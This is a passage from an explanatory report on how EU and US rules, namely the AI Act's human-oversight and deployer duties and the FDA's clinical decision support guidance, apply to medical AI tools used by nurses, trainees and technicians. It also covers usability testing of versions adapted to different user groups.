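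The main objection to no-fault compensation is its cost. More patients qualify, and the New Zealand reforms increased both access to compensation and spending on medical injuries. Someone still has to decide which injuries are unexpected and how serious an injury must be to qualify. Critics also argue that hospitals and doctors have less reason to be careful if nobody can sue them, and the same could apply to a software company. No-fault compensation is still the better way to pay the patient in the chest-pain case, but regulators would have to do more to make tools safe.

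### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU's AI Act sets duties for makers of "high-risk" AI systems, which can include AI in medical devices, and for the organisations that use them. The Act calls these organisations deployers, and in a hospital the deployer is normally the hospital itself.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires makers to supply instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and what could reduce it, foreseeable risks, measures for human oversight and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of patients. The information has to be clear to deployers, so a maker could meet this duty with a document that the hospital's IT department reads and no nurse ever sees. The article doesn't require the warnings to appear beside the advice, where a junior would need them.

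European Commission's *Article 14* deals with the people who oversee the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the maker has to enable them to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital has to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A night resident usually has the authority to override a flag on a head scan but may lack the competence to judge when to. A radiographer may know that the patient moved but have no authority over the report. The hospital could divide the work, with the radiographer checking the images, the resident judging the flag and a senior doctor settling doubts by phone.

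A hospital might instead name a daytime consultant as the overseer. That would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. A consultant who first checks the report at 8 a.m. can correct it, but can't prevent a treatment that a resident started at 3 a.m.

The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is weaker than it may seem. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to set a clear standard for when an overseer recognises this bias or understands a system's limits. Knowing about the bias doesn't reliably prevent it either, since a 20-hour course on AI did not stop doctors from being misled by planted errors. Hospitals would learn more by counting how often staff accept wrong advice in test cases than by checking that they attended a course.

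Article 26 also requires hospitals to monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If a tool shows users different versions, the log should record which version each person saw. Otherwise, an investigator couldn't tell whether the junior doctor had seen the warning that the consultant saw.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Devices in the high-risk category must comply by 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Under the earlier timetable, described in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), all the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The same regulation softens the general duty on staff training. Organisations must still take measures to help staff develop their knowledge of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it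 reaches a sufficient level.

The duties could change again before 2028. AI devices currently fall under both the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a December 2025 Commission proposal to make the device rules the main framework.

EU data protection law already generally protects people from decisions with significant effects made by software alone. Holm and colleagues cite official guidance that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A hospital might struggle to show this if a junior approves every suggestion without understanding it.

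### Which tools escape device regulation in the United States?

US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency revised on 6 January and corrected slightly on 29 January, explains the four conditions. The software must meet all of them:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
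2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The guidance gives many examples, and small changes in purpose can move a tool from one side of the line to the other.

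| Software | How the FDA treats it |
| --- | --- |
| Warns about an interaction between two drugs | Not a device, if the user can review the basis |
| Estimates the long-term risk of heart disease from the patient's record | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules, if only one output is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met |
| Does the same for the next 24 hours | A device |
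| Looks for abnormalities in a CT scan or heart tracing | A device |
| Warns staff about possible sepsis or stroke | A device |

The second row reflects the most important change in the revision. Software that gives a single recommendation would normally fail the third condition, but the FDA now says it won't enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the revision keeps many existing policies, so it is not a fundamental shift towards deregulation. The change could still matter for trainees, since even experienced critical care physicians sometimes copied a poor recommendation when given only one.

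### Does the exemption fit nurses and technical assistants?

The FDA counts registered nurses, licensed practical nurses and technologists as health care professionals if a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified them. A tool for nurses can therefore qualify for the exemption. A version for assistants without any of these credentials probably couldn't, because the FDA treats recommendations to people who are not health care professionals as a device function.

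The fourth condition is harder to meet. In the FDA's examples of software that passes, the intended user has enough time and training to understand the guidelines or studies behind the advice. A kidney specialist can judge a list of treatments for kidney failure against the guidelines, but a dialysis technician shown the same screen may not be able to. If the maker names both as users, the software seems unlikely to meet the condition for both. None of the FDA's examples covers this problem.

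Adapting the explanation could help. The FDA recommends describing how the software works at a level of detail that suits the intended user, with the most relevant information first and more detail available, which is close to progressive disclosure. But simpler wording can't replace missing training, and leaving information out can change a tool's legal status. In one FDA example, software that ranks treatments for depression counts as a device partly because it doesn't make the full study reports available. By the same reasoning, a maker that let doctors open those reports but hid them from nurses could turn the nurses' version into a device.

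The exemption rarely covers the tools most relevant here. Software for radiographers, sonographers and sleep technicians usually analyses images or signals, so it fails the first condition. Urgent warnings for nurses don't qualify either, because the FDA considers that people have too little time to review the basis for them, and it notes that automation bias increases when action is urgent. Tools that trainees use at night will often be devices for the same reason. The FDA oversees devices, but that doesn't guarantee that a tired user can spot their errors.

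For the slower tools that do qualify, legal status depends on what the software is intended to enable rather than on what users do, so it does not change if a resident could open the guideline but never does. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that they meet the fourth condition, and makers whose users include juniors would be wise to do it.

### What must a maker test if each group sees a different version?

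IEC 62366-1, the international usability standard for medical devices, defines a user group as a subset of intended users who differ from the others in ways likely to influence how they interact with the device. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to consider users' knowledge, experience, education and training, and where they will use the device. FDA guidance from 2016 on human factors (how people use equipment and make mistakes with it) recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group in the final test.

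Either job title or experience can therefore define a user group. A maker that gives juniors a different screen because they are less experienced can hardly claim that juniors and seniors use the software in the same way. It should test each version with the people who will see it, on the tasks where a mistake could cause serious harm. With 15 people in each group, a tool with separate versions for doctors, nurses and technical assistants needs 45 test participants. If each profession also has a junior and a senior version, it needs 90.

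Testing each version separately would still miss some of the risks of adaptation. A maker should also test what happens when:

- someone gets the wrong version, for example because a junior uses a colleague's login
- a nurse and a doctor with different screens discuss the same patient by phone
- the advice is wrong, at a busy moment with no senior in the room

Testing 15 people is enough to find common problems but not rare ones. A screen that confuses one user in ten has a 79% chance of confusing at least one of the 15, but a screen that confuses one in fifty has only a 26% chance. So small a test also can't show whether juniors accept more wrong advice than seniors, so a maker that claims its adaptive version makes juniors safer needs a much larger experiment.

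Software that writes a new explanation for each user is harder to test, because test participants see only a sample of what it might write. If the finding, its uncertainty and the known failure conditions are fixed text for everyone, the maker can at least test the exact words every user will read.
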